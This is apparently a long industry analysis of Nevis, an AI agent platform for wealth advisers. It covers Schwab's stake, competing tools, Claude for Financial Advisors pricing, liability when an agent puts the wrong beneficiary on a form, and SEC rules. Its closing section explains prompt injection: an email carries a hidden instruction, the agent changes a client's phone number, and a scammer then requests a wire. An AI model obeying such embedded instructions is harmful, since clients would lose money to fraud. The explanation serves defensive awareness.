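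Nevis sells only to very large and fast-growing firms, though, so it is a strange choice if the aim is to please the typical RIA. Wurster also promised to support firms with less than $100 million, which Fidelity is dropping. Schwab's offer on Claude is closer to what these smaller firms need. Cohen (2026) explains in *Schwab offers $4,800 credit to cover Claude enterprise seat cost for RIAs* that Schwab wants RIAs to use Anthropic's enterprise plan because of its security controls, but the plan requires at least 20 seats and most of Schwab's firms are too small to fill them. The $4,800 credit works out to $240 a seat, or $20 a month for a year.

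Both deals give Schwab some influence over which AI tools advisers use and how safely those tools connect to its systems. Schwab has good reason to want that influence. In their November InvestmentNews column, Henry-Moreland and Kitces write that custodians' platforms compete with other programs to be the one advisers keep open all day, because it is less valuable to be the back end of someone else's program. If Nevis succeeds, advisers will spend less time on Schwab's website. A stake in Nevis would give Schwab a share of the profit and a chance to shape the product.

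Nevis could also make it easier for firms to switch custodians. To leave Schwab, an RIA with 300 clients and three accounts per client would have to open 900 new accounts elsewhere and get every client's signature. Agents that did most of this paperwork would make leaving much easier. They would also make it easier to join Schwab, which may matter more now because the small firms that Fidelity is dropping need a new custodian.

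All these motives are plausible, but only Beatty's is on record. Schwab has not said how much it invested. Investors in the round bought at most about 14% of Nevis in total, and the lead investor usually puts in the most, so Schwab probably owns less than half of that, or under 7%.

A stake of that size gives Schwab little formal control. EQT got the new board seat, and a second EQT partner, Kaushik Subramanian, will attend board meetings as a non-voting observer. None of the coverage mentions a similar role for Schwab. Schwab has far more power over Nevis as a custodian than as a shareholder, because it could cripple the product for many customers by withdrawing access.

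### What Nevis gets

Schwab's investment gives Nevis credibility. When a cautious firm asks whether it can trust Nevis with its clients' data, Nevis can answer that Schwab has looked at the company and invested in it.

That should not replace the firm's own checks. In a 2025 press release about another of its programmes, Schwab warned that it could have business relationships with outside providers, that advisers were solely responsible for checking them and that it took no responsibility for the results. This is standard legal language, but it shows that a firm gets little protection from choosing a company Schwab likes.

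Nevis may also get better access to Schwab's systems. The two companies will build deeper integrations and work together on "priority advisor workflows", according to the S&P Capital IQ item on Simplify. However, other software companies already have useful access, and none of the coverage suggests they had to sell Schwab shares to get it.

In August 2026, Advisor360° (2026) began a pilot in which its software sends applications directly to Schwab through a new digital onboarding API. Schwab then asks the client to review and accept the terms, and the adviser receives the new account details. Previously, advisers had to produce the documents, collect signatures through another company and wait for the account numbers.

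Zeplyn's agents fill in Schwab's online application and leave a finished draft for a person to check and submit, according to Finovate's *Zeplyn Launches Agentic Account-Opening Workflow in Partnership with Schwab*. Zeplyn says the number of applications with missing or wrong information fell by about 80% in early pilots. It doesn't say how many applications that figure covers, but the drop suggests an approved connection is worth having.

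So the investment probably hasn't given Nevis anything exclusive. It could still get Nevis faster answers from Schwab's engineers, or let it try new connections before its competitors. A few months' head start could be worth more than Schwab's money to a company trying to automate account opening at firms the size of Focus.

### Can Nevis change anything in a Schwab account?

Neither company has said publicly whether Nevis has write access, meaning permission to change data as well as read it. Nevis probably has it for account opening, at least to the extent that it can send Schwab an application. Nevis's listing on The Wealth Mosaic advertises automated submissions for new custodian accounts, and Schwab already accepts such submissions from Advisor360°.

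Sending an application is a fairly safe kind of write access. In Advisor360°'s version, nothing happens until the client reviews the terms and accepts them directly with Schwab, so an agent that made up an application would still need a real client to approve it.

Moving money is harder to explain, because Morning Tick reports that Nevis does it, while Wurster says Schwab doesn't let language models do so. Nevis may only prepare the request for a person to submit. Or Schwab may allow transfers between accounts with the same owner, which are much less risky than payments to a stranger. Or the rule may apply only to models that clients connect themselves, not to software that an advisory firm has bought.

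The first explanation seems most likely because it fits Zeplyn's drafts, Salvi's advice that a person should always review what an agent does, and the read-only limit on Claude. It would be odd for Schwab to refuse Anthropic permission to change anything and then let a startup that uses Anthropic's models transfer clients' money unsupervised.

The answer may also depend on the type of connection. For OneVest, another software company, Schwab lists an API, single sign-on, daily data files and a trading connection. A daily file is read-only and can be a day out of date, while a trading connection can be used to change what a client owns. A company that says it "integrates with Schwab" could have any of these, so an RIA considering Nevis would need to ask which ones it has.

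The terms are also private, including whether Nevis pays Schwab for access, whether Schwab could withdraw that access at short notice, and whether Nevis promised anything in return, such as building new features for Schwab first.

### Will Fidelity still work with Nevis?

Nevis has to avoid becoming a Schwab product, because Focus also keeps client assets at Fidelity, which controls access to its own accounts in a similar way. Fidelity advertises APIs that firms can use to retrieve data, make updates and carry out transactions, and its onboarding system can open up to ten accounts at once. Fidelity could refuse to let Nevis use them, but this would annoy Focus and other RIAs that bring it a lot of business. It is more likely to become slower to share new features with Nevis, because its main competitor partly owns the company.

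Nevis might also neglect Fidelity without meaning to, because engineers building integrations for Schwab can't build Fidelity's at the same time. If opening an account took a day at Schwab and a week at Fidelity, advisers who could use either would have a reason to choose Schwab. The extra business could be worth more to Schwab than any profit on its Nevis shares, and Nevis wouldn't have to do anything improper.

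Some RIAs may worry about their data too. Schwab can already see the accounts it holds, but Nevis also has meeting notes, emails and details of accounts at other custodians, all of which would be useful to Schwab's own advice business. There is no sign that Schwab can see this data, and a small shareholder would not normally have a right to a company's customer data. A large RIA can ask Nevis for a contract that bans sharing its data with Schwab.

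Nevis has some protection against depending too heavily on Schwab because it plans to connect to more custodians and shares an investor, ICONIQ, with Schwab's competitor Altruist. Altruist has built its own AI tool, Hazel, which uses the custodian's live account records as well as the firm's CRM, emails and meeting notes, according to InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI platform with real-time custodial integration*.

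A custodian that owns its software doesn't need to negotiate over access. But Hazel's connection to live records works only for firms that use Altruist, and a firm with accounts at several custodians needs software that all of them will allow to connect. Nevis's best argument to such a firm is that it works equally well with each custodian, and Schwab's investment makes that a little harder to believe.

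## Who else wants to be the program advisers work in all day?

At least a dozen other companies sell AI software that they say will end the need for advisers to keep switching between programs, and most of them want advisers to spend the day in their software instead of Nevis's.

In theory, one central program is a good solution. Linking seven programs directly to one another takes 21 connections, one for each pair, while linking them all to a single hub takes only seven. But if three vendors each build a hub for the same adviser, there are 21 connections again, plus three new programs to log in to.

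In their November column on Nevis for InvestmentNews, Henry-Moreland and Kitces write that vendors trying to become the hub have left advisers with two or three tools that can produce the same report. Advisers then have to choose one, and may wonder why they are paying for the same feature several times.

Vendors keep trying to make the program advisers work in all day because people rarely cancel such a program, and its maker can easily sell them more features. Many now call it an "operating system", though it isn't one in the sense that Windows or macOS is. Jump and a startup called Avantos both described their products as an "AI-native operating system" in the same week, according to InvestmentNews' *‘AI-native operating systems’ get buy-in from mega-RIAs*. Other vendors use "OS" in their product names, including Advisor360° with Wealth OS and Tandems with WealthOS.

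### Where the rivals started

AI notetakers have grown fastest. Products like Jump and Zocks reached about 40,000 advisers in barely two years, according to the July issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, partly because they did a new job and didn't have to replace anything. Jump leads and Zocks is a distant second, according to InvestmentNews' *Zeplyn pivots towards ‘Agentic AI’*.

Jump and Zocks are both moving beyond meetings. Jump is testing account opening. Zocks has added Client Queries, which lets an adviser ask, for example, which clients have at least $500,000 invested elsewhere and are due for a review this quarter. To answer that reliably, Zocks needs an up-to-date record for every client, which is what a CRM is for. The July issue predicts that notetakers and CRMs will eventually compete, and that advisers will have to choose between them.

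Hazel also began as a notetaker, but it belongs to the custodian Altruist. Vanguard has since acquired Altruist, according to the September issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, so Hazel now has one of the world's largest fund managers behind it. (The sale may also have ended ICONIQ's stake in Altruist, which gave Nevis an indirect link to a custodian other than Schwab.)

Slant started as a CRM and added workflows, forms for collecting client data and AI agents. Older CRMs are expanding too. Salesforce has introduced a "Meeting Concierge" that drafts summaries and queues follow-up tasks, and Wealthbox has added a notetaker and agents. CRM makers have an advantage because firms already keep their official client records in CRMs, but they can be slow. The April issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* suggests that Wealthbox took so long to add agents that it may have a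 lot of catching up to do.

Nevis, Hamachi and JIFFYAI make software that works on top of the programs a firm already has, so the firm doesn't have to replace anything. But the software works only as well as its connections to those programs, whose makers may be competitors. A CRM maker with its own agents has little reason to give Nevis's agents good access.

Established suites have less of this problem. Orion's Denali AI and Advisor360°'s Wealth OS also put a layer over an adviser's tools, but the two companies make some of those tools themselves. InvestmentNews' *RightCapital's AI document extraction is the latest 'incumbent' AI tool* describes a slow shift in AI innovation from small startups to companies like these.

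### The closest rivals

Jump, Tandems and Zeplyn overlap most with what Nevis says it does. The figures below come from the companies, mostly through Almazora.

| Product | Main functions | Named connections | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevis | Meeting notes, client search, presentations, account opening | Schwab, Fidelity | About 20 firms, including Focus and United Capital |
| Jump | Meeting notes and follow-up, account opening in a limited test | Schwab and Fidelity (in the test), Claude | More than 21,000 advisers, at firms including Focus and Merit |
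| Tandems' Hamilton | Financial planning, rebalancing, meeting preparation, account opening, asset transfers | Schwab, Fidelity, National Financial, Pershing, FIS, Fiserv, Salesforce | More than 5,000 advisers, at firms including Wells Fargo and New York Life |
| Zeplyn Workflows | Client onboarding, account opening, moving advisers between firms | More than 30 systems | Not given |

Hamilton, an assistant built into WealthOS, is probably the most similar to Nevis. It combines seven systems and 45 tools, and sends each job to the model that suits it best, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Tandems, which was called SigFig until last year, says Hamilton can handle up to 80% of an adviser's daily tasks. That figure measures the number of tasks rather than the time they take, so correcting a phone number counts as much as writing a retirement plan.

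Tandems names large banks and an insurer as customers, while Nevis names RIAs, so the two may not compete for many of the same contracts yet. Jump is a more immediate threat because advisers at Nevis's largest customer already use it.

Prices are hard to compare because none of the coverage gives them for Nevis or Tandems, which sell mainly to firms large enough to negotiate. The July issue of the Kitces.com column says that adding a tool often costs at least $99 a month, or about $1,200 a year.

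### Claude for Financial Advisors

Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors on 14 September 2026 at Future Proof, an industry festival in California. It was the main talking point of the first day, according to Rogers (2026) in *Anthropic’s 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love*.

The product is a plugin for Claude's ordinary chat window. It consists of connectors, which link Claude to other companies' data, and ready-made workflows that Anthropic calls skills. The first version has 11 connectors and eight skills, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic debuts Claude For Advisors to augment, not supplant, existing advisor tech* (2026), another column by Henry-Moreland and Kitces.

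In the columnists' example, an adviser preparing for a client meeting would normally open Tamarac for the client's investment returns, MoneyGuidePro for the retirement projections and Zocks for the notes from last year's meeting, then combine everything in Word. With the plugin, the adviser types a short command and Claude's agents collect the data from each program and draft the agenda. Other skills check marketing material against SEC rules and measure how far a client's investments have drifted from their target mix.

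Anthropic announced five more partners on 27 October, as Rogers (2026), in *Anthropic extends reach into advisory industry with slew of new partners*, reports.

| Type of data | Connectors at launch | Announced in October |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio reporting | Addepar, Black Diamond, Envestnet Tamarac, Orion | – |
| Investments | BlackRock, iCapital, Vanguard | 55ip, CAIS, Invesco |
| Client records and meetings | Wealthbox, Zocks | – |
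| Financial and estate planning | MoneyGuidePro, Wealth.com | Conquest |
| Finding new clients | – | FINNY |

The connectors can help with fairly difficult questions. Through Wealth.com, for example, Ruth's adviser could ask how moving her retirement savings into a Roth IRA would affect her taxes.

The main gap is custody. The planned Schwab connection will cover balances, holdings, trades, cost basis, alerts and transfer status, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨Anthropic推出Claude插件 助金融顧問處理事務*. But it was not yet live when Henry-Moreland and Kitces wrote their InvestmentNews column, published on 9 November. Neither list includes Fidelity.

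Schwab's connection will also be read-only. Alison Dooher, head of AI for Schwab Advisor Services, told Cohen that Schwab will hide account numbers and leave out Social Security numbers. This is sensible for security, but it means Claude couldn't fill in Ruth's IRA application from Schwab's data even if Schwab let it submit one.

The table is missing other common programs too. Wealthbox is the only CRM listed, and the planning programs eMoney and RightCapital don't appear. A firm that uses a missing program would have to connect it another way or keep copying the data by hand.

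### What Claude costs a small firm

Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which Schwab recommends, costs $20 per seat per month, with a 20-seat minimum, plus usage charges. Cohen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out*, quotes the consultant Aaron Steinberg as saying that Anthropic estimates $70 to $120 per user per month. Geoff Moore, chief information officer of Valmark Financial Group, gives Anthropic's range as $75 to $120 and thinks it is reasonable, but says some of his advisers spend more than $300.

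The table uses Moore's range and assumes that it covers usage only, which neither of them makes clear.

| Advisers using Claude | Seats per year | Usage per year | Total per adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,800 | $900–$1,440 | $5,700–$6,240 |
| 5 | $4,800 | $4,500–$7,200 | $1,860–$2,400 |
| 10 | $4,800 | $9,000–$14,400 | $1,380–$1,920 |
| 20 | $4,800 | $18,000–$28,800 | $1,140–$1,680 |

For a firm with 20 advisers, Claude costs about as much as an ordinary adviser tool. An adviser working alone would pay several times more, mostly for 19 empty seats. This problem affects most of the nearly 17,000 RIAs that use Schwab, since about 11,000 of them manage less than $100 million. Schwab's credit covers the seats for the first year, but only for firms that signed up by 30 November. Small firms could instead choose Anthropic's Team plan, which has the same seat price when billed annually and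 includes some usage, but has fewer of the controls that Schwab wants.

Usage charges also make the bill harder to predict. Most adviser software has a flat fee, so light users help pay for heavy ones. With Claude, a firm that hands more work to agents pays more, because an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one job.

### Nevis's supplier is now a competitor

Early in 2026, Anthropic presented itself as a supplier to companies like Nevis. Peter Nolan, its head of asset and wealth management, said Anthropic provided "the building blocks, while the experts build on top", according to InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors*. Claude for Financial Advisors now prepares for meetings, searches client data and drafts follow-ups, all of which Nevis also does.

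Anthropic also sells directly to wealth managers. It is working with Rockefeller on an AI platform, and InvestmentNews' *Rockefeller taps Anthropic's Claude to build AI-enabled wealth management platform* describes the deal as one of several aimed at making Claude the industry's general AI layer.

Swan told Anthropic, probably in late 2025, that he expected Claude to power a growing share of Nevis's platform. If it does, Nevis will pay more and more to a competitor. Anthropic could raise its prices or give its own product new abilities first, although there is no sign that it has done either to Nevis.

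Anthropic's enterprise customers pay for usage at the API rates it charges software developers, so an advisory firm that uses Claude directly probably pays no less per token than Nevis does. The firm saves only what Nevis charges on top of that.

Nevis can also switch suppliers, since it already uses other companies' models as well as Claude. Its engineers would have to retest the agents after a switch, but Nevis could probably survive a steep price rise from one supplier. Switching wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling to Nevis's customers, though, and OpenAI could launch a similar product.

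Nevis therefore needs to offer something that a general model with connectors doesn't. Forrester's *Anthropic Raises The Stakes For Digital Wealth Management Platform Vendors* asks more broadly what software companies can "uniquely own" once Claude's agents arrive.

For now, Nevis's clearest advantage over Claude is in opening accounts. Nevis says it submits applications to custodians and coordinates signatures, while Claude will have read-only access to Schwab's data. This advantage may not last, since Dooher described read-only access as how Schwab is starting.

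Fitting the software to each firm is harder to copy. Nevis's engineers can find out that one office keeps beneficiaries in a CRM field and another in a spreadsheet, and build the connections to match. A firm using Claude has to do this itself or pay a consultant. Nevis is also meant for people other than advisers. According to ICONIQ, it helps operations teams streamline their processes and shows executives in real time how the business is doing. That matters more at a firm with hundreds of employees than at one where everyone works in one room.

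Some competitors work inside Claude. Zocks connected its client data to Claude and ChatGPT in April (InvestmentNews, *Fintech bytes*, 2026). In September it added seven skills to help with tasks such as annual reviews and spotting clients who might leave (Almazora, *Zocks debuts Claude plugin with seven skills for financial advisors*, 2026). Jump also has a connector and is adding its own skills.

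Nevis does not appear as a partner in the coverage of the September launch or the October additions. Joining could bring in advisers who already like Claude, and they could ask it to start an account application that Nevis's agents then complete. But those advisers would spend the day in Claude rather than in Nevis, which would become a back end.

### Why does Focus have both Jump and Nevis?

Focus Financial Partners began giving Jump to 800 advisers in January 2026, after participants in a much smaller pilot reported large time savings. Nine months later it chose Nevis as its AI platform. Both products take meeting notes. Focus's first use for Nevis is account opening, which Jump is also testing at the two custodians that Focus Partners Wealth uses.

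Swan and Focus describe the deal differently. Swan said every Focus adviser would work from Nevis "as a single AI operating system". Justin Ferri, Focus's chief operating officer, told Cohen that Focus gives its staff a set of approved tools and that nothing would change for now. As the work with Nevis develops, Focus will look at how all the tools fit together.

Ferri's account is more likely to match what advisers see in the next few months, because Focus decides what they use. Under that account, Focus can still keep Jump, drop it or use each product for different jobs.

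There are good reasons to run both Jump and Nevis for a while. In *AI tech stack overlap tests RIAs as Focus adds Nevis to Jump* (Cohen, 2026), Jay Coulter, chief executive of Titleist Asset Management, said that Focus grew by acquiring hundreds of firms, so its software was never going to be uniform. Joel Bruckenstein, a technology consultant, told Cohen that one vendor might have finished a product that the other is still building, or have a connection that the other lacks.

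Steinberg agreed that the products could have separate roles, with Jump in the meeting and Nevis in the back office. But he warned that a firm whose vendors both claim the same workflow is "buying redundancy". His rule is that each workflow should belong to one tool, and that a firm should drop any tool that duplicates another. (Steinberg runs a consultancy that helps firms make these decisions.)

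If both products listen to Ruth's meeting, each may create a task to open her IRA, and two employees could prepare two applications. If Ruth then corrects her address in one of them, Schwab might receive the uncorrected one. Coulter said that a firm can't have two systems opening accounts and that somebody will eventually have to choose.

The cost of the extra licences is unlikely to force that choice. If Jump cost $99 a month, 800 licences would come to about $950,000 a year, which is not much for a company whose clients have $570 billion. Coulter considers licences the smallest cost and worries more about bad data, training and oversight, because advisers have to learn every new tool and faults in the connections may go unnoticed until a client gets poor service.

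With 330 locations, Focus could settle the question by giving Jump's account opening to some offices and Nevis's to others, then comparing the results. Steinberg suggests recording how many hours each new account takes, how many days pass between the first meeting and the money arriving, and how often staff have to redo the work. Focus has not announced any plan for such a trial.

Focus will probably keep Jump, which advisers have used since January, for meetings and let Nevis take over account opening if Nevis works at both custodians. Nevis can still use what Ruth said in a meeting if Jump saves its notes to the CRM.

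### Will firms pay for another layer?

Henry-Moreland and Kitces object that Nevis is meant to reduce the number of programs advisers use but is itself one more to buy and log in to, though they don't dispute that it is useful. They argue that advisers lack a single dominant hub because too many companies are competing to provide it, not because nobody can build one. AI has made this worse by helping companies like Jump, Slant and Hazel add features faster, including many that Nevis sells.

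Kitces is head of planning strategy at Focus Partners Wealth, and Financial Planning's *Opening Remarks & Fireside Chat* (2025) introduced him with that title a year before the deal. No public information shows whether he had any role in choosing Nevis. His job doesn't seem to have made him more favorable to the product, since he is questioning it even though his employer bought it.

Advisers' buying habits support the objection. Only 3% to 5% of them plan to change their software in a given category each year, according to the July issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*. This gives established companies time to copy a startup's features and offer them to their existing customers. Notetakers avoided the problem because they had no older product to displace. Nevis can avoid it too by leaving a firm's other programs in place, but then the firm has to pay for Nevis on top of them.

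Coulter expects "massive" consolidation, and says he has watched many AI demonstrations thinking that a custodian or larger vendor would soon add the same thing. Steinberg predicts that within three years most firms will run two or three AI platforms, built around their custodian and CRM. Some firms won't buy these platforms. Claro Advisors, which manages only about $1.5 billion, built its own AI assistant.

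Brochado told Grigera Naón that Nevis can do the work of an adviser's other programs. Replacing even two $99-a-month programs would save about $2,400 per adviser per year. But Focus is connecting Nevis to its CRM, portfolio and planning software, and has not said it will cancel any of it.

But Swan told Stanciuc that "Nevis agents finish the work". If that is true, firms should compare Nevis's price with the cost of staff rather than other software, and an extra login hardly matters. The industry's record is a reason for caution. Overhead took up about 40% of a typical advisory firm's revenue more than 20 years ago, and the July issue puts it at 42% for large firms now, despite their spending on technology. Firms may have used the savings to give clients more service, and older software couldn't finish a job by itself, but Nevis still has to show that its agents will reduce overhead's share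 of revenue.

The most convincing reply is based on the kind of customer Nevis has. A company like Focus inherits different software with every firm it acquires. Moving all of them to one CRM or suite would mean retraining thousands of people and transferring years of client records, so adding a layer on top of the existing software could well be cheaper. AlTi said it chose Nevis partly because Nevis's software works with existing systems.

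This reply doesn't help Nevis with the typical RIA, because a firm with eight employees can choose one CRM with good AI features and avoid most of the problem. The objection is therefore a reason to expect fewer firms to buy Nevis, more than a reason to expect it to fail. The large firms that need it most also have the money to build their own software.

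## Who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake with a client's account?

In most cases the advisory firm is responsible. An RIA owes its clients the same care whether an employee or an AI agent fills in a form, and it can't hand that duty to a software company. The firm may be able to recover some of its losses from the software company, depending on their contract.

Suppose Ruth tells her adviser that her daughter Erin should inherit her new retirement account, but the name appears in the transcript as "Aaron". Ruth has a nephew called Aaron, whose details are in the CRM, so the agent enters him as the beneficiary. The adviser approves the form between two appointments. Ruth signs it without reading it closely, and Schwab opens the account because every box contains a valid answer.

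If Ruth dies 12 years later with $600,000 in the account, the money will probably go to Aaron, even if her will leaves everything to Erin. The beneficiary form normally takes precedence over a will.

Ruth would discover the wrong account type much sooner. If the agent had picked a Roth IRA and she had moved $600,000 into it, she would find out when she filed her tax return, and she would owe well over $150,000 in federal tax. Since 2018, US tax law has generally not let savers reverse such a move. Her loss would be smaller than the tax bill, though, because she would eventually have paid tax on withdrawals from a traditional IRA, and withdrawals from a Roth are usually tax-free.

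### What does each company owe Ruth?

An RIA's fiduciary duty has two parts, loyalty and care, and naming the wrong beneficiary is a question of care. A firm can make a mistake without breaching its duty if it took reasonable precautions, but this firm would struggle to show that it did, because the adviser heard Ruth name her daughter and then approved a form naming someone else. Employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness at work, so the family would claim against the firm, whose insurer might pay.

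The SEC enforces the fiduciary duty mainly by penalising firms. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients can't sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act, the law behind the duty, although they can cancel the advisory contract and recover their fees. To seek damages, Ruth's family would have to claim negligence or breach of fiduciary duty under state law, often before an arbitrator rather than a judge.

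Erin has a harder case than her mother would have had, because she was never the firm's client. Courts in many states let an intended heir sue a lawyer who botched a will, but the law is less settled on whether an heir can sue a financial adviser who botched a form. The firm would also point out that Ruth signed the form. That may reduce what the firm owes, though Ruth was paying it partly so that she didn't have to check its paperwork.

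Nevis, or whichever company made the agent, has a contract with the RIA but not with Ruth. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Nevis's contracts are private, but if a customer paid it $500,000 a year, such a cap would not cover even Ruth's account. A fault could also affect many clients at once. If it put the wrong beneficiary on 50 forms, the RIA might have to bear nearly all of the loss.

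Schwab carried out an instruction that Ruth had signed, and custodians' agreements normally let them rely on signed instructions. Schwab would be in a much weaker position if its own staff had typed the wrong name. Its investment in Nevis probably doesn't affect its liability, since a small shareholder isn't normally liable for a company's mistakes.

An AI agent can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person. Air Canada in effect blamed its website's chatbot for giving a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but they are unlikely to let a registered investment adviser blame its software.

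### Do any rules cover AI agents?

No SEC rule appears to deal with AI agents specifically. The SEC proposed a rule on outsourcing by advisers in 2022 and another on conflicts of interest in predictive software in 2023. Either could have applied to products like Nevis, but the agency withdrew both in June 2025.

The general rules still apply, and together they cover most of what could go wrong with Ruth's form.

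| Rule | What it requires of an RIA | What an examiner might ask about Ruth's form |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rule | Written policies to prevent violations, a yearly review and a chief compliance officer | Is there a policy for approving forms that an agent prepares, and do staff follow it? |
| Duty to supervise | Reasonable supervision of the people who work for the firm | Did anyone notice how quickly the adviser was approving forms? |
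| Record-keeping rule | Keeping specified business records, generally for five years | Can the firm show where the name "Aaron" came from? |
| Regulation S-P | Protecting client information and overseeing the companies that handle it | Who else could see Ruth's Social Security number? |
| Marketing rule | No misleading advertising, and evidence for factual claims | Did the firm advertise that a person checks every form? |

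These rules predate AI agents and fit them imperfectly. The duty to supervise applies to people, so it covers the employees who use an agent more clearly than the agent itself. Keeping records for five years would be enough for the Roth mistake, but Ruth lives another 12 years. By the time she dies, the firm could have deleted the transcript, and Erin would have no way to show what her mother said. Firms that let agents fill in beneficiary forms should probably keep the evidence for as long as the account is open.

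In *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026), compliance lawyer Leila Shaver says the SEC wants a human to review anything a firm creates with AI. That is good advice, and a firm that skipped the review would have trouble showing it took reasonable care. But none of the rules in the table explicitly requires this review or specifies how thorough it must be.

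The marketing rule matters because firms like to promote their use of AI. In 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". If an RIA's advertising repeated Nevis's figure of up to 10 hours saved a week, the RIA would need evidence that this was true at its own firm.

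A 2024 Utah law stops companies from defending themselves against some consumer protection claims by blaming generative AI. A 2025 amendment requires people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of it in certain high-risk conversations, which can include financial advice. According to Almazora, Tandems says its assistant can adjust conversations to comply with state AI laws. Laws like Utah's mostly concern software that interacts with the public, so they would affect Nevis more if it began offering AI directly to its customers' clients.

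### What will SEC examiners look for in 2027?

The SEC's Division of Examinations inspects advisory firms and publishes its priorities each year. The latest list, which the SEC (2026) announced on 23 October, covers the fiscal year that began on 1 October. It calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term, as Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*. The term doesn't mean that the SEC thinks advisers are using anything beyond ordinary AI.

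Randall says examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their fiduciary, compliance and supervisory duties. Almazora lists the activities they will focus on, including fraud detection, trading and the back-office work that Nevis automates. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) opened with a disclaimer that staff statements of this kind have no legal force, so the list creates no new rules.

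The year before, examiners were more interested in what firms said about AI. The National Law Review reported that they planned to check whether those claims were accurate and whether firms had policies for supervising their use of AI. The 2027 list puts more weight on how firms protect themselves from criminals who use AI, for example to fake a client's voice, according to the law firm MoFo, which Hunter cites.

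*SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will look at advisers that have grown through mergers or have widely scattered branch offices. This priority has nothing to do with AI, but it could matter a lot to Nevis's largest customer, Focus Financial Partners, which fits both descriptions and is now connecting a new AI platform to the software its acquired firms use. If one office lets an agent submit forms after a quick look and another checks every line, an examiner could reasonably ask which office is following company policy.

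Examiners also plan to use AI. Hunter quotes the law firm Proskauer as saying that examiners "may simply find more", even when looking for the same things. For example, software could compare a firm's advertising with thousands of its approval records, which no human examiner would have time to read.

Most firms that fall short won't face a lawsuit from the SEC. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, fewer than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The Division of Examinations oversees more than 34,000 firms and other organisations. Even if each action had been against a different one of them, that would be only about 1%. More often, examiners tell a firm what to fix. (WilmerHale warns against taking comfort from the low number, because the SEC's leaders see the past year as a starting point.)

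Hunter reports that on the day the SEC published the priorities, it settled with an adviser that had failed to implement its programme for preventing identity theft. The penalty was $175,000. A firm could make the same mistake with AI by writing a policy that requires human review and then letting staff approve the AI's work without reading it.

In a July survey, 85% of advisory firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025, according to Almazora (2026) in *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*. About 72% had increased their compliance testing of it. But Shaw (2026) reported in August, in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, that few firms had clear policies on human oversight or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity.

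DeepVest, a company that sells AI to advisers, has published nine questions for them to ask vendors. Nevis has publicly answered two, on training models with client data and on independent security audits. It has not answered the question about error rates, whose answer would most help an RIA decide how carefully to check the forms.

### Client data and recorded meetings

Putting the wrong name on Ruth's form isn't a data breach, because nobody saw anything they shouldn't have. Sending another client her completed application, which contains her Social Security number, would be a breach.

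Regulation S-P, the SEC's rule on customer information, now requires advisers to have a written programme for detecting, responding to and recovering from breaches, according to ArentFox Schiff's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*. The National Law Review reports that firms managing at least $1.5 billion had to comply by 3 December 2025 and smaller ones by 3 June 2026. Hunter says MoFo expects examiners to start testing whether these programmes work.

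The rule also makes RIAs oversee the companies that handle their client data, which would include Nevis. An RIA must ensure that these companies report a breach to it within 72 hours of discovering it. The RIA must then tell affected clients as soon as practicable, and within 30 days at most, unless it investigates and finds that the breach is unlikely to cause them serious harm. Ruth might hear about a breach at Nevis as much as 33 days after Nevis discovers it.

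Nevis in turn passes some client data to the companies whose models it uses, so an RIA needs to know what data those companies may keep. The same problem arises when advisers use a chatbot directly. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the planning company Wealth.com, told Cohen that Anthropic encourages advisers to use enterprise plans instead of personal licences because they offer more privacy and security. But the plans' minimum size deters small firms. Tyrone Ross, who runs a small RIA and a crypto software company, has an enterprise plan at the software company but individual plans at the RIA, which holds the client data.

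Advisers may need consent before using an AI notetaker to record a call. Federal law lets a person record a conversation they are part of without telling the others, but about a dozen states, including California and Florida, generally require everyone's consent. If Ruth is in Florida and her adviser is in New York, the safest course is for the adviser to ask Ruth and anyone else who joins, such as Erin, for consent at the start of the call. If either of them says no, the adviser has to switch the notetaker off and take notes by hand.

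The SEC examiners' new handbook states that staff do not consent to AI notetaking tools in meetings, Hunter reports. An RIA that leaves its notetaker on for every video call could annoy the examiner at the start of an examination.

Recording a conversation can also create records that the firm must keep. Shaver told Randall that notetakers "quietly create business records" that the SEC may want to see. Hoyle (2026), who works for the archiving company MirrorWeb, expects examiners to check whether archives keep messages in context. In Ruth's case, the firm would need to keep the agent's summary, which says "beneficiary: Aaron", with the sentence it came from, and preferably the audio, because the transcript has the same mistake.

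### Can an email take control of an agent?

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish them. An email to the firm might contain an instruction to change a client's phone number, written in white letters on a white background. A person wouldn't see it, but an agent could follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Filters and better training stop many such attacks, but not all.

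Ordinary fraud is already a serious problem for advisers. In InvestmentNews' *SEC will prioritize AI scams and spoofing in 2027 examinations* (2026), Henry-Moreland and Kitces write that no third party has more authority to move a client's money than the adviser, yet advisory firms tend to have weaker security than custodians. Many firms therefore call the client before sending money to an outside bank account. The columnists warn that a call may soon not be enough, because AI can imitate a voice from a short recording.

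Prompt injection could make that call even less useful:

- A scammer breaks into Ruth's email account and sends her adviser a message with a hidden instruction.
- The agent, which has permission to update contact details, replaces Ruth's phone number in the CRM with the scammer's.
- A week later, the scammer writes from Ruth's account and asks the firm to wire $80,000 to a new bank account.
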